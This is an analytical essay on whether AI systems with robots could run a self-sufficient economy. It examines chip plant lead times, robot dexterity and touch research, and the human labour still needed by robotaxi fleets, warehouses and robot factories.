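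### Whether chips would limit growth

Running the existing chip plants would keep a machine economy supplied, but a growing one would also have to build new plants. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving who models how fast an automated economy could grow, doubts that chips would limit that growth. In comments posted as djbinder, he argues that chip production, even if expensive, is too small a share of the physical capital an economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. He adds that he has not studied the question in detail and that a chip bottleneck could be hidden within a broader sector in his economic data.

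Critics answer that more spending may not speed up such a complex industry. A small share of the cost can also be misleading, just as vitamin parts' small share of the mass is.

The lead times are certainly long. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in April 2026 that a chipmaker needs two to three years to build a plant and another one to two to begin mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026). Suppose the total is four years and the economy doubles every year. Plants that builders start today will then open in an economy 16 times as large:

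Plants under construction for each working plant = 2⁴ − 1 = 15

Work would have barely begun on most of the 15 plants under construction. If builders spread the spending on each plant evenly over the four years, the unfinished plants would tie up about 4.4 times as much capital as the working ones. If working chip plants made up 1% of the economy's capital, working and unfinished plants together would make up only about 5%. If the economy doubled every two years instead, three plants would be under construction for each working one.

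Binder's answer on cost is fairly convincing, but equipment is a harder problem. ASML would also have to double its output every year, as would the companies that make its mirrors and lasers, and each of them would need to build its own machines and train workers or robots. Expanding the sector works only if every specialised supplier can expand at about the same rate.

The Samsung engineer's essay is the most detailed case against fast growth. The engineer concludes that if AI did all computer-based office work at ten times human speed, yearly growth in capacity for advanced chips would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The engineer thinks even capable humanoid robots would add little, because the plants are already automated and technicians are fairly quick to train. Entry-level courses take 8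 to 10 weeks, and a full qualification takes two years.

The engineer calls the growth figures a guess, and they cover only the next two to three years. A new plant takes longer than that to reach mass production, so almost nothing could raise output much in that time. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about what robots could do over a decade. It also covers how much faster the industry would grow with robots, whereas self-sufficient AI would need robots only to replace the technicians, not to raise output.

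The current boom shows how far money can speed up the expansion of chip production. In July 2026 TSMC forecast 1.9 times as much spending on equipment as it had the previous December. It is building or expanding 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, compared with four or five at a time in the past (박, 2026, *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*). TSMC still expects to fall short of demand, partly because it cannot find enough skilled construction workers. Robots that could do construction work would ease that shortage, which counts in Binder's favour.

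Extra money has so far raised chip prices much faster than chip production. The president of TSMC Europe expects worldwide chip sales of about $1.7 trillion in 2026, more than three times the 2023 total, but much of the increase comes from higher prices. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts the market's growth in constant dollars at only 11%.

History also gives some support to the critics. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that chipmakers have used better chips to make better chips for decades. Their industry outgrew the world economy, but its growth never became explosive. But people did much of the work, and their numbers could not double every year, so the record does not settle what would happen without that limit.

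### What robots need and what frontier AI needs

Much of this dispute is about the most advanced chips, and a robot's body needs few of them. Its motor controllers, position sensors and power electronics mostly use chips made with older, simpler processes. A humanoid with 22 joints might contain about 100 chips. A million such robots would need 100 million chips, or 0.01% of the roughly one trillion semiconductor devices sold each year. Bain's *Technology Report* warned in 2024 that a rise in demand of about 20% could cause a shortage. It would take two billion of these robots a year to raise total demand that much, though one scarce type of chip could run short far sooner.

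Plants for older types of chips are also quicker to copy. TSMC's first plant at Kumamoto in Japan, which makes such chips, went from the start of construction to mass production in under three years. But Tseng writes in *From AI Gold Rush to Fab Reality* that investment in the present boom is going mainly to advanced processors and memory, while many plants for older chips depend on government support.

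The AI system that controls the robots is more demanding, whether it runs in their bodies or in a data centre. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research company SemiAnalysis, expects the supply of EUV machines to become the main limit on AI computing by 2030. He thinks it could cap new capacity at 200 gigawatts a year, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026). That cap would limit companies competing to build the largest models, but 200 gigawatts is an enormous amount of computing capacity for machines that only need to keep themselves running.

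They might not need EUV. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, without it. According to Nvidia's figures, the A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as the later H100 and draws 400 watts instead of 700. A data centre using A100s would therefore need about three times as many chips, and 1.8 times as much electricity to run them, to do the same work. That could be workable for a machine economy with plenty of power, especially if its AI models became more efficient.

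This makes the case for older methods stronger than the comparison with robot bodies alone does. Yet an A100 still needs pure wafers, stacked memory, advanced packaging and deep ultraviolet machines that very few companies can build. Processes from another 20 years earlier would avoid some of those requirements, and many more countries have mastered them. The resulting chips would be good enough to control a robot's joints, but a large AI model would need so many of them that the size of the data centre could cancel out the benefit of simpler chips.

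## Whether robots are limited by their bodies or by their control

Know-how and working chip plants would be of little use to a machine economy if its robots could not do the physical work, and today's robots can do only a small part of it. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra asked whether humanoids are not yet very useful because of bad bodies or bad brains. A more exact version of the question is which maintenance and manufacturing jobs today's robots could do if a perfectly competent mind operated them.

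Whether robots are limited by their bodies or by their control affects how soon self-sufficient AI could arrive. If control is the limit, better software could make every existing robot more useful within months. If it is bodies, engineers would have to develop better hands, and factories would then have to build millions of them. Cotra leans towards control, which she thinks was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. Lee doubts that robots will soon match the abilities and durability of a human body, however good the software becomes.

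### Teleoperation as a test

Teleoperation, in which a person directs a robot's movements from a distance, is one way to tell whether a robot is limited by its body or its control. If the operator can do a job this way, the robot's body must be good enough for it, so if an AI system fails at the same job with the same robot, the problem is in its control.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the operator may have an awkward controller, a delayed picture and no sense of touch. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *ALOHA Lightning*. Seven volunteers with little or no experience of teleoperation used two robot arms to put a battery into a remote control. In one version, they moved a second pair of arms, which the robot copied. In the other, they held handles on the robot's own grippers and guided them directly. They worked up to three times as fast this way.

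A person guiding a gripper by hand may move it faster than the robot's motors can, so the team also trained control software on both kinds of demonstration. After learning from hand-guided movements, the robot inserted the battery by itself in 5.7 seconds on average and succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 17.9 seconds and 55% after learning from teleoperated movements. Simple two-jaw grippers could therefore work much faster and more reliably than they had appeared to under remote control.

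The robotics company Physical Intelligence got a similar result in *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), in which a robot improved by trial and error at plugging in an Ethernet cable. Its median attempt took 66 time steps, compared with 146 for people operating it remotely, and half of its attempts were faster than the fastest human demonstration. The practice needed only 15 minutes of robot data, but took two hours in total because of resets and other delays.

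A robot's body sometimes limits its speed. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) describes 16 people who moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and then through a robot. With the robot, the instrument's path was 21% shorter, but its average speed was only a quarter as high. At that speed, the work should have taken about 3.2 times as long (0.79 ÷ 0.25), and it took about three times as long. The robot's joints lose accuracy above 1.5 millimetres or 1.5 degrees a second. The controls also caused delays, since participants spent 40% of each trial neither aiming nor inserting the instrument. A perfect operator could remove those pauses but would still have to work within the joints' speed limit.

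Teleoperation tests also provide little evidence about endurance. Plugging in one cable by remote control shows that a robot's hand can do the job, but not that the hand would last a year of doing it.

### The case that control is the limit

Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that "hardware is not the bottleneck for robotic automation." People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but because they could not see or think, engineers had to program every movement in advance. Binder argues that once AI can provide the control, it will be worth building general-purpose machines for it to operate.

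These examples show that machines can do skilled work under good control, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary repair. Binder himself notes that remote manipulators were worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so their owners accepted slow and expensive work. People also prepare the workplace, as when staff position the patient for a surgical robot and change its instruments.

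Binder's other example is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. People farm and weld with these hooks, which is good evidence that much manual work doesn't require five jointed fingers. But the wearer still has a human shoulder, human balance and often a natural hand on the other side, and can feel some of the load through the cable and harness, so the hook is weaker evidence that the work doesn't require touch.

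### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, makes the best-known case on the other side. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that humanoids cannot learn to use their hands well from the data their makers are collecting. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment, but anyone can check the reasons he gives.

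He starts with speech, images and text, where learning from huge amounts of data has worked. In each area, he argues, engineers first turned the raw signal into a form that preserved what people need to perceive. Telephone engineers, for example, had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, and there is no established way to record, store, transmit and replay it. Figure and Tesla were planning to train their robots mainly on videos of people working, which do not record what those people's fingers feel.

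Brooks illustrates how much this leaves out with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Different receptors respond to different things, such as steady pressure or the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

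The experiment supports Brooks less than it first seems, because the woman did light the match. Taking four times as long might be acceptable for machines that did not have to compete with human workers. But she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and see what she was doing. When a reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently, Brooks replied that such a person could not reach into a bag and pick out an object by feel. Repair work involves many similar problems, such as finding a connector behind a panel.

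Much of this argument is about control, since it concerns what robots can learn from their training data. Brooks also suspects that they are learning the wrong thing. Current methods usually train a robot to choose its next movement from what it senses now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. On the limits of robots' bodies, he writes that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industry. Most robot hands are still two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

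Legs are another weakness. Human tendons store energy from one step and release it in the next, while humanoids keep their balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors. If such a robot falls, its legs can swing hard enough to injure someone. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass, and the energy in its movements, by about eight, so Brooks advises staying three metres away from a full-size one. That danger could slow the spread of humanoids while people are around. It would matter much less without people, although a falling robot could still break itself or nearby equipment. Wheels would avoid most of the problem on a factory floor, but they wouldn't help on a ladder or in a ditch.

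Brooks told another reader that he did not object to robots that use sensors other than cameras. He predicted failure only for robots trained solely on ordinary video, and several teams have since tried other approaches.

### Connectors, cables and screws

*Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of a general-purpose AI model on a repair-like job. The researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a robot arm with a two-finger gripper, three cameras, force readings and touch sensors on the fingers. The model had no training for the task, but it had written instructions on how to interpret the readings. Between the model's decisions, a fast controller limited the force.

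Each trial began with a plug in the gripper and the socket in view. Across 15 types of connector, the robot fully inserted the plug in 136 of 150 trials. It succeeded every time with the five easiest types and 78% of the time with the five hardest, which were very small or very tight. On a real PC, with different lighting and socket positions, it succeeded in 29 of 30 trials with three types of connector.

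The gripper was good enough for this job, and most of the delay came from control. A successful insertion took 378 seconds on average. The model spent about 90% of that time thinking and requesting observations, and the arm moved for only about 36 seconds. Memory of earlier attempts and prioritised access to the model cut the time for one type of power plug to 96 seconds.

When Shan and colleagues hid the force readings from the model in simulation, its success rate across four tasks fell from 95% to 82.5%. On the insertion task, it succeeded in seven trials out of ten, compared with eight before, but it always relied on a hard final push, whereas with the readings it had usually eased the peg into the hole. Brooks is therefore partly right, because vision was often enough to finish the job but not to do it gently, and a robot that pushes hard while making repairs will eventually break something.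 When the team removed both the fast force control and the force limit, every insertion failed.

The same model did much worse in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026). On real robots, it could reliably pick up objects and put them down, but it succeeded in only 40% of trials overall and failed some tasks completely. It lined objects up badly, chose unsafe grips and planned movements that the arm could not make. In a simulated test of movements that combine shifting and turning an object, it succeeded 11% of the time. These tasks differ from plugging in connectors, so the gap between the two studies doesn't show exactly how much the written instructions and force control contributed. But most of the failures that Zhou and colleagues describe are errors in choosing movements, which a better model could avoid with the same arm.

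Robots with software for one particular job are more reliable. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed robot that worked for just over five hours on a live production line for electric motors at their own company's factory, Neuromeka. It pushed flexible cables through holes with 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres to spare and soldered them in place. It succeeded in 322 of 324 operations and took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers. In both failures, the software registered the cable as fully inserted too early. People still loaded the parts and removed the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes.

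The robot sensed touch mostly through the table, where a force sensor under the motor detected when a cable was stuck. The cameras could not see this clearly. When a cable stuck, the robot pulled back a few millimetres and tried again. Sensors in the workplace can therefore provide some of the touch sensing that a robot's fingers lack, at least when the work is brought to the bench.

*Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that cables and connectors are difficult for robots to handle because cables bend, connectors come in many shapes, and too much force damages them. These difficulties also apply to repair. The paper's robot learned from up to 300 teleoperated demonstrations and used a fixed camera and a force sensor to insert connectors of five shapes with over 90% success.

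Taking machines apart is even closer to repair, because the robot has to handle a product in whatever condition it finds it. *Robotic Agentic Platform for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Disassembly* (2026) compares three ways for a robot to find screws and nuts, with 204 attempts for each.

| Who removed the fasteners, and how they found them | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, at positions a person had taught it | 97% | 24 minutes |
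| Robot, from one camera scan | 57% | 29 minutes |
| Robot, from a scan that it corrected as it came close | 83% | 36 minutes |
| Person | 100% | 17 minutes |

When the robot was taught where the fasteners were, its body was good enough to remove nearly all of them. It had more trouble finding them by camera, which suggests that perception and control limited it. But a small piece of hardware mattered just as much. The robot removed 97% of the fasteners with a 15-centimetre tool extension and only 47% with a 6-centimetre one, which could not flex and search around the screw head as well.

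A tiny camera had a similar effect in *Graph-Based Adaptive Planning for Coordinated Dual-Arm Robotic Disassembly of Electronic Devices (eGRAP)* (2026). Two robot arms took apart hard drives from three manufacturers, ten times for each manufacturer, in an average of 21 to 22 minutes. Each drive had 24 screws. Without the camera to guide the final alignment, the robot removed only about three of the seven screws in the lid. Neither a tool extension nor a small camera requires a breakthrough in robot hands, so a limit in the body may be easy to fix once it is found.

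Success rates in this field often cover only part of a repair. *PACER* (2026) describes a robot that learns to remove five kinds of component from computer motherboards. Each method had 100 test trials, but the scored part of each trial ended before the removal itself. Most of the other experiments start with the part in reach and in good light. A robot repairing a power station would first have to get to the fault and open the casing, and each extra step lowers the chance of finishing. A robot that completed each step 91% of the time would finish a ten-step repair without an error only 39% of the time. It could often retry a failed step, but not if the failure had snapped a connector.

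### Why hands with fingers are harder

These results all come from simple grippers or tools. Hands with many joints are much further behind, and they are difficult both to control and to build. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the model struggled to coordinate the fingers' contacts when moving objects within a many-jointed hand. With specialised control software, it succeeded in five of ten trials on a dexterity benchmark.

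Speed is also a problem for a large model that controls a body directly. In one of the team's simulations, 30 seconds of walking took 250 decisions of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The simulation was paused during each decision, but a real robot would have fallen over. Large models therefore need smaller, faster controllers for balance and grip, which human-designed robots already have.

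Elon Musk has a strong interest in saying that humanoids are nearly ready, so his complaints about hands deserve some weight. In October 2025 he said that the hand and forearm of Optimus were harder than the entire rest of the robot, according to Teslarati's *Tesla is stumped on how to engineer this Optimus part*. A year later he called fine motor skills "shockingly difficult". Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder* reports two of his reasons: a hand has to be precise and forceful at the same time, for example to drive a small screw into wood, and soft touch sensors tend to break after a few thousand uses. A warehouse robot could reach that many uses in less than a day.

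Physical Intelligence's robot has driven a 3-millimetre screw into a robot arm using an electric screwdriver, whose motor supplied the twisting force. The robot had to align the screwdriver's tip, about ten centimetres from its grip, to within a millimetre. This suggests that a robot with the right tool can avoid some of the problems of a human-like hand, though such a tool helps little with a job that requires fingers in a narrow gap.

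Tesla's plans imply that control is also unsolved. The company intends to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise a wide range of tasks to produce training data, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*.

Cotra and Binder have the stronger case on bench work, because plain grippers can already plug, screw and solder, and the software is improving fast. Lee and Brooks are more convincing about work done by feel in awkward places and about the durability of robot hands. With perfect control, today's robots could probably do a large share of assembly and module replacement, but they would still damage their fingers, run down their batteries and fail to reach some parts.

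### Redesigning the work for simple robots

If robots cannot match human hands, people or AI systems could change the work instead. Binder points out that factories demand dexterity because people designed every process around workers with hands. A drill can be part of a robot's arm, so the robot does not need to grip it and pull its trigger. Kim and colleagues did this with their soldering iron, and also gave the robot a fixed seat for the motor and a holder for the cables. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, but adds that someone might have to redesign all the world's machines "to have bigger knobs or something".

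This kind of change has already happened in shipping. Brooks describes how soft packaging and suction-cup grippers developed together, because a suction cup can pick up a soft parcel faster than any other robot hand. Parcels are an easy case, however, because shippers use new packaging for every order, while industrial equipment stays in use much longer. If owners replaced transformers only when they wore out, after 35 to 40 years, about three-quarters of the existing ones would still be in use after ten years.

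Fast growth would shorten the wait for machines that suit robots. If an economy doubled its stock of machines twice, at least three-quarters of them would be new, and designers could have made all the new ones suitable for robots. But the first new machines would have to come from old factories, whose valves, panels and cable runs suit human hands. If people disappeared before the redesign had gone far, AI systems would have to keep enough of those factories running with the robots they had.

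Robots could adapt existing equipment gradually, for example by fitting larger handles to old valves or cutting wider openings in panels. When they could not reach a broken part, they could replace the whole unit that contained it. A robot that cannot reseat a small component in a crowded rack might still be able to pull out the server and take it to a bench, where fixed clamps, good light and force sensors would make the fine work easier. This would require more spare servers, because each one would be out of use while it waited for repair. Robots would still have to repair buried cables, and turbines too big to move, in place.

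## How much human work robot fleets and robot factories still take

Companies already use robots to drive taxis, move goods in warehouses and help build other robots, but they also pay people to support those robots. Companies want to save on wages, so this labour is a rough measure of what the robots cannot yet do for themselves. It falls into six kinds.

| Kind of work | What people do | Does it need hands? |
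|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Advise a machine that is unsure how to proceed | No |
| Recovery on site | Free, restart or tow a machine that has stopped | Yes |
| Cleaning and charging | Wipe sensors and seats, plug in cables | Yes |
| Repair | Replace worn or broken parts | Yes |
| Manufacture | Assemble new machines | Yes |
| Upstream supply | Make the parts, materials and power | Yes |

The last column matters most for self-sufficient AI. Remote assistants look at camera images and send advice, so a capable enough AI system could take over their work without any new machines. The other five kinds of work need robots that can do the physical tasks.

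A ratio of people to machines means little unless readers know which of these jobs it includes. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, repeats the figure that Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, had 1.5 workers for each car. The New York Times, which first reported that figure in 2023, was describing Cruise's whole operations staff. Cruise's former rival Waymo has one remote assistant for every 43 cars, but this counts only the remote assistants at work at a given moment. The two ratios differ by a factor of more than 60, but they cover different groups of workers, so that factor doesn't measure the difference in total staff per car.

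### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. They supported 3,000 vehicles, which gave more than 400,000 rides and drove more than four million miles a week. There are 168 hours in a week, so:

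3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 assistants ≈ 43 vehicles per assistant

70 assistants × 168 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride

The second figure is an upper limit on the help an average ride receives, because assistants spend part of each shift waiting for requests. Waymo's cars drive about ten miles per ride, including miles driven empty, which would take a human driver half an hour at 20 miles an hour. Remote assistance therefore takes at most about 6% of the labour that driving would.

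Keeping 70 Waymo remote assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 employees on 40-hour weeks, before any allowance for holidays and training. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* wrongly describes the whole fleet as relying on just 70 people, which is only the number on duty at any one time. Waymo employs roughly one remote assistant for every ten vehicles.

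When a Waymo car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and the next free assistant looks at the scene and replies. The software then decides whether to follow the advice, so the assistant is not driving the car remotely. Waymo also has a tool that lets specialists prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at two miles an hour, but by February it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's staff have more control and can, as a last resort, drive a robotaxi remotely at up to ten miles an hour.

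Nobody outside these companies knows how often their cars need human help. US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the number a trade secret in its reply, which the office published in one file with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo did say that requests per mile have fallen and that its software resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers.

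The staffing figure gives a loose upper limit on the number of requests. If each request took 30 seconds of an assistant's time, 70 assistants could handle at most 1.4 million requests a week, or one for every 2.8 miles of driving. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. That is good evidence of progress with obstacles, but the total number of interactions is unknown, so it does not show how much human work remains.

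The assistants also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. An AI system would not have to be perfect to do the job as well as people do.

Several of the companies design their vehicles to act safely if no help arrives. An Aurora truck that gets no reply is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars stop and wait, and the company may send somebody out if remote advice cannot solve the problem. These rules keep other road users safe, but a truck cannot make deliveries while it waits at the roadside.

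### The people at the depot and on the street

Waymo told Markey in its letter that remote assistants are a relatively small part of the staff who support its fleet. The others include mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, cleaners, security guards and drivers who test the software. Waymo mentions hundreds of such jobs in the cities where it operates but gives no total.

Many of the people who service Waymo's robotaxis work for other companies. Transdev supplies depot workers, and the car dealer AutoNation repairs the fleet in Atlanta. Electrek's *Waymo taps fleet giant Element to scale its robotaxi service* reports that Waymo has handed charging and maintenance coordination in San Diego to the fleet manager Element. A count of Waymo's own employees would therefore miss much of the physical work.

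The best available figures come from Jalopnik, which reports that Waymo has more than 3,800 vehicles in 14 cities and about 70 workers at each depot. One depot that size per city would mean 980 workers, or about one for every four vehicles. The estimate is rough because the San Francisco area has several depots and some cities probably have small ones. A reporter for Business Insider's *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* (2026) saw at least 40 people in the break room one afternoon. Despite this uncertainty, depot work seems to employ two or three times as many people as remote assistance does.

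In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed one of these contractors, who parked the cars in the right places, charged them, collected their data and dealt with technical faults. According to Jalopnik's summary of the interview, the job paid $29 an hour and came with a week of training. Other staff cleaned the cars, which on weekend nights often meant wiping up vomit.

Some of this labour could be automated quite easily. Waymo used to pay people to move cars around its lots. Now a car that needs charging drives itself to an available charger and shows a low-battery symbol, and a technician plugs it in, according to *Waymo's investments in San Francisco may be paying off* in the newsletter Understanding AI. A robot arm could easily plug in the cable, or a company could redesign the car and charger to connect by themselves, as robot vacuum cleaners do. Waymo may still use a technician because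 the same person also does several other jobs.

Recovery is harder to automate because the machine could be anywhere. Skye Jacobs, in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20*, describes Waymo cars that cannot leave because a passenger has not shut the door properly. Waymo pays a local contractor $20 or more to close it. One towing company near Los Angeles gets up to three calls a week, some for flat batteries. Another operator told the Washington Post that finding the car can take ten minutes to an hour. Shutting a door takes a second or two, so nearly all the labour is in reaching the car. A door motor would remove this job, but a fleet spread over a city will always have some machines that stop far from help.

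Many machines can also stop at once, which averages don't show. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the traffic lights went out and dozens of Waymo cars halted at junctions. So many sent requests at once that the remote assistants fell behind, and towing companies had a rush of calls. On 4 July 2026, according to Guillaud, fireworks and traffic jams left many of the cars with flat batteries, which made the jams worse. A machine economy would have the same weakness on a larger scale, because a blackout would stop many of its robots just when they were needed to repair the grid, unless some had their own power supply.

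Repair takes more skill than any other work at the depot. WSB-TV's *Former mechanic claims he lacked safe tools for repairing Waymos* describes technicians opening the high-voltage batteries of Waymo's Jaguars and working near live wires. The mechanic, Michael Shannon, claims that his workshop lacked insulated gloves and tools in 2025, which Waymo disputes. A robot would not need the same protection for itself, though a short circuit could still destroy it and the car. Fortune (2026) lists changing tyres and calibrating sensors among the jobs that Waymo expects people to keep. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, was arguing that robotaxis had not eliminated jobs, so she had a reason to stress the human work, but these jobs do exist.

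A taxi fleet is an imperfect guide to how much human work a machine economy would need. Without passengers to leave doors open or dirty the seats, much of the cleaning and vehicle recovery would disappear, though tyres, batteries and sensors would still wear out. But taxis are fairly easy to maintain compared with other machines, because they drive themselves to the workshop and mechanics have been repairing cars for over a century.

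### Figure's robot at BMW

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is the most detailed public account of a humanoid at work. It describes an 11-month deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot, Figure 02, had one task, which was to pick up three sheet-metal parts and place them on a fixture, where industrial robots welded them. It had to place each part to within five millimetres and finish each cycle in 84 seconds, with at most 37 seconds for loading.

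Figure reports that its robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and handled more than 90,000 parts. It also says the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 weeks. Full shifts for all 11 months would have come to about 2,400 hours, so the robot was not working full shifts for roughly half the deployment. The reported hours are consistent with the announcement's mention of "six months of daily runtime".

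They also fit what BMW told reporters at the time. In February 2025 Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune that only one Figure robot was working in the plant at any time. It practised outside production hours until some point in March, then began doing the same limited task in live production.

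At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds. At the required 84 seconds a cycle, the work would have taken 700 hours. The other 550 hours may include practice, waiting for the production line and time lost to faults. Figure gives no breakdown, so the slower average could be due to a slow line or a robot that often stopped.

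Figure set a target of zero interventions per shift, counting each time a person has to pause or reset the robot. It has not published the actual number. Its accuracy target was to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so the robot could misload two of them and still meet the accuracy target, but it would miss the intervention target if a person had to step in. This hardly matters in a car plant, because workers are nearby. Without people, another robot would have to detect a crooked panel and straighten it.

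Hardware failures are equally hard to judge. Figure calls them "minimal" but doesn't give the number of failures or the hours each one took to fix, so nobody outside the company can work out the robot's repair load. The forearm failed most often. It packs three directions of movement into a small, hot space, and a circuit board there passed signals to the wrist through cables that bent as the arm moved. Figure sensibly removed the board and the moving cables from its next model, Figure 03. It has since retired all its Figure 02 robots, so the record of how they aged will not get any longer.

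### Warehouses, delivery robots and military drones

Warehouses have used robots for longer and in much larger fleets. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in July 2025. That October the New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that the company used about 1,000 robots at its most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, and employed a quarter fewer workers there than it would have without them. More than 160 people at the site worked as robotics technicians.

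That is about one technician for every six robots. If the site runs around the clock and each technician works 40 hours a week, fewer than 40 are on duty at a time, or about one for every 26 robots. Robots have taken over much of the carrying, but the warehouse still needed three-quarters of its ordinary workforce, and Amazon says it requires 30% more maintenance and engineering staff than older sites.

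Most of those machines are simple wheeled platforms on a flat, clean floor that Amazon designed for them. A humanoid has many more joints to wear out, so humanoids may need more than one technician for every six robots until their makers improve them. On the other hand, Amazon has little reason to keep its technicians constantly busy, because a stopped robot can hold up a whole section of the building and an extra technician costs little by comparison.

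Starship had more than 2,700 pavement delivery robots in late 2025 and has long said that they do about 99% of their driving without help. The remaining 1% can include the difficult part of the job. On a two-kilometre delivery, it could be 20 metres, about the width of a main road. A robot that needed a person only to cross roads would therefore reach 99% but still be unable to finish most deliveries alone. The figure also excludes loading and unloading. The robots have no arms, so a restaurant worker puts the food in and the customer takes it out.

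An aircraft with no pilot on board can still need a large staff. In 2011 the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, and fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter mission, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a Predator stays up far longer than a fighter and many of the 168 people were analysing its video. AI can now do some of that analysis, so the total would probably be lower today. The mechanics who serviced the engine and loaded the missiles would be harder to replace.

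Crews on both sides in Ukraine fly small attack drones into their targets, so nobody has to repair the drones after a mission. All the labour of maintaining the fleet goes into making new ones. Denain and Rivière put that output at more than two million a year, from an industry that began in small workshops. A machine economy could likewise scrap broken robots instead of repairing them, but it would need factories that could replace robots as fast as they broke down, and a much larger supply of parts.

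### Factories where robots help to build robots

FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has run parts of its factories near Mount Fuji unattended since 2001. In a widely quoted account from 2003, its robots were building about 50 new robots a day and could work for up to 30 days without supervision. Between these periods, people still had to restock the lines, service the machines and deal with whatever had gone wrong.

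FANUC also makes more of its own parts than most robot companies, including motors and controllers, so it is closer to self-sufficiency than a plant that only assembles robots. But it still buys many of its precision reducers from a specialist, Nabtesco, and employs roughly 10,000 people across the company.

Retold stories about automated factories tend to understate the number of workers. Writers often say that a Philips plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, makes electric shavers with 128 robots and only nine people, who check the quality. The New York Times visited in 2012 and found several dozen workers on each shift, which was still only about a tenth as many as at a sister plant in China. The figure of nine may count only the quality checkers.

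Percentages of automation have the same problem. Leju Robotics and the equipment maker Dongfang Precision have opened a line for humanoids in Foshan, in southern China, where machines do 92% of the "key processes", according to People's Daily Online's *Automated humanoids production line in place*. The report does not define a key process or give the number of workers. Suppose machines do 23 of 25 key processes, or 92%. If each automated process takes two minutes and each of the two manual ones takes 20, people do 40 of the 86 minutes of work, or nearly half. Engineers usually automate the short, repetitive steps first, so the share of human labour could well be higher than 8%. People may also do work that Leju does not count as part of a key process.

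The line can place its most precise transmission parts to within 0.02 millimetres during assembly, but somebody must first make those parts to the same accuracy.

UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, where robots do the carrying, is planned to finish one robot every ten minutes. As MixNews explains, this is the interval between finished robots, not the time it takes to build one. Many robots are on the line at once. Global Times reports that each completed robot goes through more than four hours of tests, so at the planned pace at least 24 robots would always be in testing.

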